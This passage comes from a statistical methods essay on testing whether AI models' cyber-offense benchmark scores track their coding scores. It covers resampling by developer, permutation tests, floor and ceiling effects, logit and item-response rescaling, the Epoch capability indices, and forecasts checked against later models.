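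A correlation can still be due to chance even if it holds when any one model is left out. Among the eight invented models, the correlation of −0.76 stays between −0.60 and −0.90 whichever model is left out, but the effective number of models is too small to support any conclusion.

Leaving out one model at a time also misses problems that a whole family shares, so the analyst should then leave out each developer in turn. The correlation among the nine models is 0.94 without B or C but exactly zero without A, so all of the evidence comes from A being ahead on both tests.

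*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, recommends leaving out each group in turn and reporting the resulting estimates in a table or chart. If the estimate can't be computed without one of the groups, the guide says the original result probably shouldn't be believed. With three or four developers as the groups, this check can reveal that a result depends on one of them, but not whether that developer or the others are the exception.

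The analyst also has to decide what counts as a group. Krakauer lists DeepMind separately from Google, which owns it. Models could instead be grouped by family within each company. *Cluster-Robust Inference* describes a cautious rule of using whichever grouping gives the largest standard error, but warns that standard errors from only a few groups tend to be too small, sometimes much too small.

### Shuffling the residuals

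A permutation test asks how often a correlation this large would arise if cyber scores had no connection with coding scores. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, compared ten ways of doing this when there is another variable to hold constant. One of the two that worked best, the Freedman–Lane procedure, goes like this for cyber scores:

1. Predict the cyber scores from release date and coding scores together, and record how strong the coding effect is, for example as a t-statistic.
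2. Predict the cyber scores from release date alone, and keep the residuals.
3. Shuffle these residuals among the models and add them back to the predictions from date. The artificial cyber scores keep the trend but have no real link to coding.
4. Repeat the first step with the artificial scores.
5. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original one, with a coding effect at least as large as the real one.

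Removing the date trend from both scores and then shuffling one set of residuals slightly overstates the significance of their correlation. The dangers of this method are well known, according to *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*. The original residuals are uncorrelated with date, but shuffled ones aren't, so the shuffled correlations come out a little too small. With eight models, a correlation between residuals has to reach about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, but this method would set the threshold at about 0.71.

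Shuffling scores to test a correlation doesn't require them to be normally distributed, but it does require the models to be interchangeable. If we shuffle the cyber scores of the nine invented models individually, at most one arrangement in 84 gives a correlation of 0.93 or more. This result is less convincing than it looks because it treats A's three models as three separate successes.

The alternative is to move each developer's cyber scores as a block. Three developers have six arrangements, and two of them give 0.93 because swapping B and C doesn't change the result, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The smallest possible p-value with three developers is 1/6. Four developers have 24 arrangements, which lowers the minimum to 0.04, reached only when the real arrangement gives a higher value than all the others. Blocks also have to be the same size, so a developer with five models can't be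 swapped directly with one that has two.

Shuffling has a similar problem, because it destroys any resemblance between each model and the last. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, explain that the shuffled correlations are then often too weak, which produces too many false positives. Their test instead slides one series along the other, which preserves the order. To reach the 5% level, it has to drop 19 values from each end of one series, so it needs more than 40 models in sequence. With ten models, its p-value could hardly get below 0.25.

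### Resampling by family

Another check is to build samples by drawing developers at random, with replacement, and keeping all the models of each developer drawn. One sample might contain developer A's models once and developer C's twice. The spread of the correlation across many such samples roughly measures its uncertainty.

With the nine invented models, two thirds of the samples give a correlation of 0.93 and the other third give exactly zero, either because A is missing or because A is the only developer in them. This split describes the evidence better than an interval of 0.70 to 0.99, but it doesn't mean there is a one-third chance that the true correlation is zero. The method can show that a result is fragile, but three developers allow only 10 different samples and four allow 35, which is too few for a trustworthy interval.

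Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, gives similar advice about studies that compare models. Running each of five models 20 times still gives a sample of five, because the conclusion is about models, not runs. With fewer than five independent models, Lin considers all methods for grouped data highly unreliable. The results should then count as a description of the models tested, with resampling used only as a sensitivity check. If the models from one developer are nearly interchangeable, the same caution applies to a sample from three or four developers.

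### Counting the versions tried

None of these checks accounts for choices that readers can't see, some of which developers make internally. Yang and Chen report that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public ranking platform before a release and then released the best. The best score in such a test is partly due to luck. If five equally good variants had independent errors of 7.9 points, the best score would on average be about 9 points too high.

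Similar variants tend to have similar chance errors in their scores, so picking the best one inflates its score less than if the variants were independent. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 related variants call for as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. The number of variants is usually undisclosed, so they estimate how many there could be before a published lead would no longer be convincing.

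Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of models from different providers that were ranked next to each other on a large leaderboard. The higher-ranked model had a statistically significant lead in only three pairs, even with no allowance for hidden variants. Spearman correlation depends on rank order, so when models are this close, the result is partly due to chance.

Developers may test several variants of a model and publish scores for only one, which can bias the correlation between cyber and coding scores in either direction. If they choose the variant with the best coding score, luck inflates that score but not the cyber score, and the correlation weakens. If they choose based on both scores, developers that try more variants will tend to have more inflated scores on both tests, and the correlation rises.

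An analyst who can choose among two coding tests, three cyber tests, two rules for counting attempts and three ways of removing the trend has 36 possible correlations to report. If the 36 were independent and no real link existed, the chance of at least one result being significant at the 5% level would be 84%. They overlap heavily, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Lin recommends naming one or a few main analyses before looking at the data and disclosing every comparison tried, including abandoned ones. For the 36 correlations, an analyst could mark the one chosen in advance and publish the others beside it. If the correlations range from −0.2 to 0.9, readers need to know that range before they see the highest one.

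## Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test has a floor effect when most models score near zero and a ceiling effect when most score near the maximum. Testers call a test with a ceiling effect saturated. More models and better statistics can't recover differences that the test didn't measure.

Eight invented models, in order of release, show what this does to a correlation.

| Model | Coding | Cyber | Cyber gain |
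|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 6 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| 7 | 80 | 99 | 9 |
| 8 | 90 | 100 | 1 |

The models rank in almost the same order on both tests, so Spearman's ρ is 0.99. Pearson's r is 0.94 for all eight models, but only 0.82 for the first four and 0.87 for the last four. Coding scores rise by 10 points with each model, whereas 80 of the 100 points gained on the cyber test come between the fourth and sixth models.

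Steady progress in hacking ability can produce the S-shape in the table if the test's tasks are of similar difficulty. While models are too weak for nearly all the tasks, a large improvement adds only a point or two to their scores. Once they are about as good as the tasks require, the same improvement adds 40 points, and after that there are hardly any points left to gain. The sharp rise in hacking scores once coding scores passed 50% could therefore reflect steady progress. It could also reflect a real jump in ability, and no statistic computed from this table alone could distinguish the two. Either way, r is below 1 because the points lie on a curve, which doesn't mean that the skills are loosely connected.

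### Ties and clusters

The S-shape doesn't affect Spearman's ρ, but ties complicate the calculation. Models with the same score each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, so models 1 and 2 both get a cyber rank of 1.5. The shortcut formula doesn't work with ties, so the analyst should compute Pearson's r on these ranks.

The test loses more information when more models score 0 on it. If five of the eight models scored 0 on the cyber test and the three best at coding scored 5, 20 and 60, in the same order as on coding, ρ would be 0.87. The order of the other five on coding wouldn't affect ρ, because the cyber test can't rank them. Ten of the 28 possible pairs of models would give no information about whether models that are better at coding are also better at hacking.

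Near-ties can mislead more than ties. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 40 tasks will solve at least one of them in about a third of its runs, so one of two equally weak models can easily rank above the other by luck.

The opposite error occurs when old models are at the floor of both tests and new models are at the ceiling of both. Suppose four old models score 1, 2, 3 and 4 on coding and 4, 3, 2 and 1 on cyber, while four new ones score 96, 97, 98 and 99 on coding and 99, 98, 97 and 96 on cyber. Within each generation, models with higher coding scores have lower cyber scores. Yet r is 0.999 across all eight, and even ρ is 0.52. If the tests were slightly coarser, so that every old model scored 0 and every new one scored 100, both coefficients would be exactly 1, because the eight models would amount to two observations and two points always lie on a straight line.

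### How fast cyber tests have gone from floor to ceiling

*Cybench*, introduced in August 2024, tested eight models on 40 tasks and rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. The longest time was 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken humans longer than 11 minutes, although most attempts at the quicker tasks succeeded. Differences between the models' scores therefore came almost entirely from a few easy tasks.

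AI World puts GPT-4o's Cybench score at 12.5%, or five tasks. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI capabilities, lists Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) at 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) at 55%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved all 35 of the tasks Anthropic could run in each of ten trials, and said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. The setups differ, but the scores show that Cybench went from mostly unsolved to fully solved in about 20 months.

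A correlation between Cybench and a coding test therefore depends heavily on the period the models come from. It would be high across models from 2024 to 2026, but it could be close to zero among the leading models of 2026 because their Cybench scores hardly differ.

ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, stayed useful for a much shorter time. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed it among the new tests that could still reveal large gaps between models. By September, OpenAI had reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, the same model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, scores from the two versions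 don't belong in one benchmark series.

Scores on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) newest simulated network went straight from floor to ceiling. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then solved it in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to last much longer. It tested the models with their safeguards off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than it had intended.

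Three models that score 0, 100 and 100 provide very little evidence about a correlation. If GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0, also has the lowest coding score, r must be between 0.5 and 1, whichever Astra model is the better coder. The scores also can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding or whether the other two could have passed a harder test. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about reliability, since a model that succeeds 76% of the time would solve 11 out of 11 tasks about once in twenty tries.

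Time and cost are more informative here because they have no ceiling at 100%. Constantin gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two models had the same success rate, but the later one was clearly more efficient. For models that always succeed, an analyst could use the cost of a solution as the cyber measure, provided the coding measure also accounts for cost. The analyst would need to handle price changes separately.

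The measured improvement between the same two models depends on how difficult the test is. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of short challenges. Success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On Zero Energy, the two models were 100 points apart. The newer model could be far better at network attacks than the 6-point gain suggests, because 6 points was the most any model could have gained. In evasion, success rose only from 51% to 52%. There was plenty of room to improve on those tasks, so the result is evidence that the newer model was hardly better at them.

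### A time horizon that ran out of long tasks

Time horizons should be less vulnerable to ceilings, because hours have no upper limit, but measuring them requires tasks long enough for models to fail. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months.

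Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. GPT-5.5 succeeded in every attempt at five of the six, and Mythos Preview in every attempt at all six. These results set a lower limit on each model's horizon but almost no upper limit, so the institute shows very wide error bars for both models and says both are at the limit of what the tasks can measure.

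Both models achieved this under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that the institute can't calculate horizons. The cap makes the test harder, but a model that would need 3 million tokens to solve a task fails it, so the score partly reflects how efficiently the model uses tokens. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth long task on every attempt once the institute removed the cap.

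AISI points out that its doubling time for cyber tasks is close to the one for software tasks, which it estimates at 4.2 months since late 2024, based on data from the research non-profit METR. The similarity is weak evidence for the by-product claim, because it is another shared trend, with only one growth rate per skill to compare. The cyber figure also depends on the cap and on very few long tasks.

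### Ceilings below 100%

A test can be saturated well before scores reach 100%, because some tasks may be impossible. A task's description may be too vague, the grader may reject correct answers, or the vulnerability may not allow the attack that the task demands. Anthropic found, for example, that some successful submissions in its Cybench runs had been counted as failures. The effective ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could get.

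CyberGym is one of two cyber tests for which Epoch AI estimated an effective ceiling. It has 1,507 tasks in which a model receives a description of a known vulnerability and must write code that triggers it. Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague, so it treats 95% as the maximum score. It suspects that the true maximum is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described vulnerability counts. According to Epoch AI, leading models can cause some crash in more than 95% of the tasks if any vulnerability counts. Mythos Preview's official score of 83% may therefore be closer to the ceiling than it looks.

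ExploitGym has 898 real vulnerabilities, and a model has to use each one to run code of its choosing on the target. Some of the vulnerabilities probably don't allow that. The test's developers told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of them do, so Epoch AI sets the ceiling at 65%, or about 584 tasks. The commentary by noze gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the ceiling is right and OpenAI used the same tasks, the model solved about 65% of the solvable tasks.

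A floor can also be above zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. This matters for tests of cyber knowledge, where a model that scores 27% may know nothing about the subject. It rarely matters for CTF tasks, because a model is very unlikely to guess a flag.

Dividing every score by the same effective ceiling leaves r and ρ unchanged, because it only changes the units. The ceiling matters when the analyst applies a transformation that stretches the scale near its ends, or averages several tests with different ceilings.

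### Dropping tests and changing their difficulty

The easiest remedy is to leave out any test on which most models score near zero or near the effective ceiling. The analyst should set the cutoffs, perhaps 5% and 95%, before computing any correlation, because an analyst who has already seen the results may be tempted to call a test saturated when its correlation is unwelcome.

Dropping the individual models at the floor and ceiling is much riskier. In the opening example, this removes the distortion but also most of the data, because only models 4, 5 and 6 score between 5% and 95% on the cyber test. Their coding scores are 50, 60 and 70 and their cyber scores are 10, 50 and 90, so r is exactly 1.

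Dropping only the tasks that every model fails also doesn't help. If no model solves 20 of a test's 40 tasks, removing those 20 doubles every score but leaves both r and ρ unchanged. Only tasks that some models solve and others fail can separate the models, so the solution is to add more of them.

Testers can get more information from existing tasks by giving partial credit. A Stanford page with task-by-task results for *Cybench* lists the fraction of subtasks that each of the eight original models solved. The averages run from 0.07 for Llama 3 70B to 0.26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On one cryptography task, Claude 3 Opus earned two thirds of the credit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned half and Llama 3.1 405B earned none. All three would have counted as failures if only captured flags were scored. But partial credit helps only if the subtasks are real steps towards the flag.

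A larger token budget can also lift models off the floor. "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulated attack on an industrial control network, has seven steps. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at both budgets, averaging 0.1 steps at 10 million tokens (among seven models) and 1.4 steps at 100 million (among five). An average of 0.1 steps is barely distinguishable from the score of a model that did nothing.

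Allowing more attempts can also push scores to the ceiling. Doroshenko gives GPT-5.5 a pass@12 score of 96.3% on OpenAI's professional-level CTF tasks. If the attempts are independent, its average success rate on a single attempt could be as low as 24%. The scores may therefore be bunched near the top because of the number of attempts, in which case pass@1 results for the same models would be much more useful.

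But changing a test's difficulty may not affect all models alike. On Anthropic's Firefox test, nearly every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic also ran a version without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly did better on that version. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised the two bugs as promising but couldn't turn them into working exploits, and that without them it explored the other bugs more thoroughly.

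RAND suggests in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that CTF tests may be approaching saturation, and recommends environments with active defenders. These environments would leave room for scores to rise, but they would also test additional skills, such as avoiding detection. If cyber scores then correlated less with coding scores, the cause might be the new skills rather than the wider range of difficulty.

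### Logits

A logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. If a model solves s of n tasks,

logit = ln[s/(n − s)]

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. The cyber scores in the opening example, 1, 10, 50, 90 and 99, are now 2.4, 2.2, 2.2 and 2.4 apart, so the apparent take-off becomes almost steady progress. For these five models, the correlation with coding rises from 0.98 to more than 0.999.

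Scores of exactly 0% and 100% have no logit, because the formula would require the logarithm of zero or division by zero. The usual solution is to add half a task to both the successes and the failures:

corrected logit = ln[(s + ½)/(n − s + ½)]

If the invented cyber test has 100 tasks, this raises r from 0.94 to 0.985 for all eight models and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the first four. It doesn't change ρ, because the models' order stays the same.

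The correction has a serious weakness on short tests. These are the values for a test with 40 tasks, the length of Cybench.

| Tasks solved | Corrected logit | Change if the model solves one more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| 38 | 2.73 | 0.54 |
| 39 | 3.27 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 4.39 | |

On a logit scale, going from 39 to 40 solved tasks raises the score by as much as solving ten or eleven more tasks in the middle of the range would, even though the difference could be one lucky attempt. Logits can therefore give far too much weight to differences near the ceiling, although without logits those differences count for too little.

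The value for a perfect score is also partly arbitrary. If the analyst adds a tenth of a task instead of half a task, 40 out of 40 becomes 5.99 rather than 4.39. With the half-task correction, a perfect score on a 500-task test becomes 6.91. Two models that solve every task therefore get very different values if one took the 40-task test and the other took the 500-task test.

One way to limit the damage is to give less weight to scores with large errors. The standard error of the corrected logit is roughly

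√[1/(s + ½) + 1/(n − s + ½)]

which is 0.31 at 20 solved tasks, 0.83 at 39 and 1.42 at 40. The analyst should also report the correlation with and without the models at the extremes. If it changes a lot, the result depends on scores that the test measured badly.

For a test with an effective ceiling c, the formula becomes ln[p/(c − p)], where p is the model's score. A score of 60% gives 3.4 with a ceiling of 62%, 2.5 with 65%, and 1.8 with 70%. Near the ceiling, the result depends mostly on the analyst's guess about how many tasks are possible. A score of 30% is much less sensitive to that guess, giving −0.15 with a ceiling of 65% and −0.29 with 70%.

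### Why rescaling comes before detrending

Subtracting a straight-line trend from percentage scores leaves the S-shape in the residuals. The line that best fits the opening example's cyber scores predicts −19% for the first model and 106% for the last. Neither score is possible, so the residuals at both ends reflect the limits of the scale more than they reflect the models.

When scores on both tests follow an S-curve over time, their residuals can correlate strongly even if no model is ahead of trend on either test. For example, this happens with seven evenly spaced releases if the logit of the coding score rises by exactly 1 each time, the logit of the cyber score rises by exactly 2, and both scores are 50% for the fourth model.

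| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Cyber | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% |

Both abilities follow their trends perfectly, so adjusting for date leaves no variation to correlate. But subtracting a straight line from each set of percentages leaves residuals that correlate at 0.98. Both sets are above their lines at releases 5 and 6 and below them at release 7, with the reverse pattern in the first half. Converting the unrounded scores to logits before subtracting the lines leaves residuals of zero.

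A test's ceiling can also hide a real lead over the trend. When the trend score is 50%, a model whose cyber ability is one logit above trend scores 73%, a residual of 23 points. When the trend score is 99%, the same lead raises the score to only 99.6%, a residual of 0.6 points. Detrended percentages would make the first model look exceptional and the second ordinary.

The logit transform has to come before taking residuals, because residuals are often negative and the logit is undefined for negative values. Both the cyber and coding scores need rescaling.

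### Censored scores and item response theory

Another approach is to treat a score at the limit as incomplete information. Statisticians call such a value censored. A perfect score then means "at least this good" and a zero means "at most this good". The best-known method, the Tobit model, assumes that each model has an unobserved score y* that can go beyond the limits:

y* = a + bx + e

Here x is the coding score and e is a normally distributed error. The recorded score is y* if y* is between 0 and 100, 0 if it is lower, and 100 if it is higher. For each model between the limits, the analyst calculates how probable its exact score is. For each model at a limit, the analyst uses the probability that y* lies beyond that limit. The analyst then chooses the values of a and b that make the whole set of results most probable. If coding scores also reach limits, a version with two unobserved scores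 can estimate the correlation between them.

A Tobit model works best when a measurement stops abruptly. It suits the cyber time horizon well, because an analyst could enter Mythos Preview's horizon as "longer than the tasks can measure" instead of inventing a number. It works less well for the opening example, where only three of the eight cyber scores are exactly 0 or 100. The model would treat scores of 1 and 99 as exact, although the scale compresses them almost as much as it does 0 and 100.

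Statistical models that account for censoring also can't distinguish between AI models whose scores are all at the floor or ceiling. If every old AI model scores at the floor on both tests and every new one scores at the ceiling on both, the correlation that makes the data most probable is 1, so the method reproduces the cluster error.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, uses the result of every task instead of the total score. In a common version, the probability that model m solves task i is

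P = 1/(1 + e^(−aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ)))

where θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the task's difficulty and aᵢ is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. Solving a hard, sharply separating task is then better evidence of ability than solving an easy one.

A task's information about a model's ability is aᵢ²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50% and about 25 times smaller when P is 99%. A saturated test with 500 tasks can therefore provide less information about a leading model than 25 well-chosen tasks. Because the method also estimates task difficulty, models can take different sets of tasks as long as the sets overlap enough.

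Item response theory still can't give a finite ability estimate for a model that solves everything, unless the analyst adds an assumption about how abilities are distributed. It also needs many models to estimate each task's difficulty, and Cybench started with eight. Cybench found that human solution times were a strong indicator of difficulty for AI, so an analyst could fix each task's difficulty, bᵢ, according to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it. Time-horizon studies similarly use human time to measure task difficulty.

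### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

Task-by-task results are often unpublished, but an analyst can apply a similar formula to total scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for many benchmarks at once. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

predicted score = 1/(1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, models with an ECI of 140 and 150 should score 50% and 88%. Models at 160 and 170 should score 98.2% and 99.8%. The same 10-point increase in capability raises the score by 38 percentage points from 140 to 150, but by less than 2 from 160 to 170.

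If a benchmark's scores rise steeply with capability, they go from floor to ceiling over a small range of capability. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark whose scores rise more gradually can distinguish models over a wider range. Epoch's index combines easy, medium and hard benchmarks, so it can place GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even if no single test separates all the models between them.

In the original version, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. Because they compared percentages rather than logits, one extra solved task near the ceiling couldn't change a model's estimated capability much. Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

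Ho and colleagues checked the index against METR's time horizons for software tasks by fitting a line on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median was 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, after their scores were converted to logits. SWE-bench Verified did worse than predicting the average. Some of the index's advantage may come from covering more models, but the result suggests that a joint scale is a better measure of general capability than one rescaled benchmark.

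Floors and ceilings still affect the index somewhat. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the scores on them are low and lie on the flat part of the curve. Errors in a benchmark also create a ceiling that the basic formula doesn't account for. Because the index uses total scores, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, a problem that item response theory would avoid.

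A single capability number also hides specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code. A cyber scale built the same way could hide a similar emphasis on security.

### What the Cyber ECI can and can't show

Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for software engineering, mathematics and cyber tasks. For software engineering and mathematics, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in that field alone. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160.

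The general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so the Cyber ECI needs an extra step:

1. Epoch AI adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general collection and fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The first version, in June 2026, had only about fifteen.
2. It fixes the difficulties and slopes from this joint fit.
3. It re-estimates each model's capability from the cyber scores alone.
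4. It repeats the estimate on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

This solves much of the floor and ceiling problem, because old models can get their values from easy tests and new models from hard ones. The Cyber ECI could also be correlated with the software engineering index, but Epoch AI scales all its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, and warns against using them to compare long-run progress between domains.

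If cyber ability grew twice as fast as general ability, scores on each cyber test would go from floor to ceiling in half the time. The joint fit gives each model only one capability number, so the faster rise would appear as steeper curves for the cyber tests, and the Cyber ECI would still rise at the general pace. A chart on which the cyber and software engineering lines rise together for three years is therefore no evidence that the two skills are linked.

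The joint fit can alter Pearson's r, which a change of units alone can't do. When few models have taken both an old cyber test and a new one, the fit must estimate the difference in difficulty between the two tests partly from the models' scores on coding, mathematics and other subjects. The fit itself then produces some of the long-run correlation between the Cyber ECI and the other indices.

Departures from the common pace are more informative. Epoch AI says its domain indices can still reveal a one-off jump, such as Mythos Preview's lead over the cyber trend, or a family of models whose scores in a domain move from below its general level to above it. The cyber scale also remains useful for comparing models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses it to place GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

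## Testing the relation on new models

A correlation describes models the analyst has already seen. Predicting the next model's cyber score from its coding score is harder, because the analyst has to commit to a number before anyone runs the cyber test.

Cyber and coding scores can stay highly correlated in new models even when the old relation no longer predicts cyber scores accurately. Suppose every old model scored 20 points lower on cyber than on coding, and every new model scores 10 points higher on cyber. Pearson's r could be 1 within each group, but a cyber forecast based on the old models would be 30 points too low for every new one.

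### A prediction that can fail

The analyst fits a line that predicts cyber scores from coding scores, using past models only, and publishes the forecast for the next release with a 95% prediction interval:

ŷ ± t·s·√[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here ŷ is the predicted cyber score, s is the typical size of the line's errors on past models, x₀ is the new model's coding score, and t is about 2.4 for eight past models. The last term widens the interval when the new model's coding score is far from those of earlier models, as is nearly always the case for a new leading model.

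The eight invented models whose residuals correlated at −0.76 can serve as the past models. The fitted line is

predicted cyber score = −27.0 + 1.24 × coding score

The rival forecast uses only the release number, which gives 84.5 for a ninth model, with an interval of 69.5 to 99.5. If the ninth model scores 89 on coding, exactly on trend, the coding forecast is 83. The two forecasts are then so close that hardly any cyber score could distinguish between them. If the model scores only 70 on coding, the coding forecast is 60, with an interval of 42 to 78. A cyber score of 62 would then fit only the coding forecast, while 73 would fit both.

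So a new release is informative only if its coding score is unusual for its date. Many such releases will be small, cheap models, which tend to be weaker at everything, so a forecast from coding scores can easily beat one from dates. A third forecast, from a general index that excludes coding and cyber tests, would show whether coding adds anything specific. With real scores, the analyst should also work in logits, because the interval for the cyber score of the model that scores 89 on coding goes up to 104%, above the maximum possible score.

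One release is weak evidence, so the analyst should add up the squared errors over several. If the coding forecast misses three releases by 4, 6 and 5 points and the date forecast misses them by 9, 8 and 2, the totals are 77 and 149, so the coding forecast's squared error is 48% lower.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* makes its predictions in advance, though for software tasks. It uses a general capability score to predict 80% time horizons of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview. It also predicts a 50% horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, but warns that the longest task in METR's collection takes 30 hours. METR could test the 80% predictions, but it would need longer tasks to test the 50% prediction.

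### The forecasts of February 2025

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench eleven months ahead. They predicted both scores from a general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers, rather than predicting the cyber score from the coding score. They used a straight line to project the best models' rating at each date and an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a score on each test.

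They first tried several methods on 38 older models and six tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group's scores from the groups before it.

| What the forecast used | Typical error on later models |
|---|---|
| General score from the other tests | 6.8 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 8.0 points |
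| Training compute | 10.2 points |
| Release date | 14.6 points |

Predicting a model's score from its results on other tests gave less than half the error of predicting it from its release date. This supports the idea of a general ability, but none of the six tests measured hacking or software engineering, and the sample included many models that were never among the leaders.

For record-setting models alone, predicting scores directly from date gave an error of 12.5 points, while predicting a Chatbot Arena rating from date and then a score from that rating gave an error of 9.5. The improvement probably comes from the shape of the curves and from the extra models that Pimpale and colleagues used to fit the second step. It can't come from measuring the new model's ability, because both forecasts use only the model's date.

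They then ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with the same simple agent software, which allowed 50 messages and two million tokens per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this software and 62.2% with the best public agent software. Because the software made such a large difference, they made one forecast for low elicitation, meaning little effort to get the best out of a model, and one for high elicitation. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is a reasonable check on the forecasts for January 2026.

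| Test | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | about 82% |

Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 with its own well-developed setup, so the high-elicitation forecast is the fair comparison. Opus 4.5 scored about 16 points above that forecast on Cybench and about 6 points below it on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used only some of Cybench's 40 tasks. If it ran 35, as it later did for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.5 would still have scored 72% on the full set after failing the other five, which is above the forecast.

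If general ability had risen faster or slower than expected, both scores should have missed their forecasts in the same direction. The relation between general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, and each score must therefore have changed. One possible cause is cyber-specific training, since Anthropic had already worked on finding and patching vulnerabilities for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another is elicitation, since Pimpale and colleagues noted that far less effort had gone into eliciting Cybench scores. Their high forecast for Cybench may therefore have been too low from the start.

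A ceiling effect doesn't explain the shortfall in coding. Rathod (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so scores could still rise above 80.9%.

### Ahead of the cyber trend, or ahead of expectations?

Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the cyber trend and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead, compared with a forecast based on release date. If a model that is 7 months ahead in cyber is also 7 months ahead in coding, a forecast based on its coding score would have predicted its cyber score.

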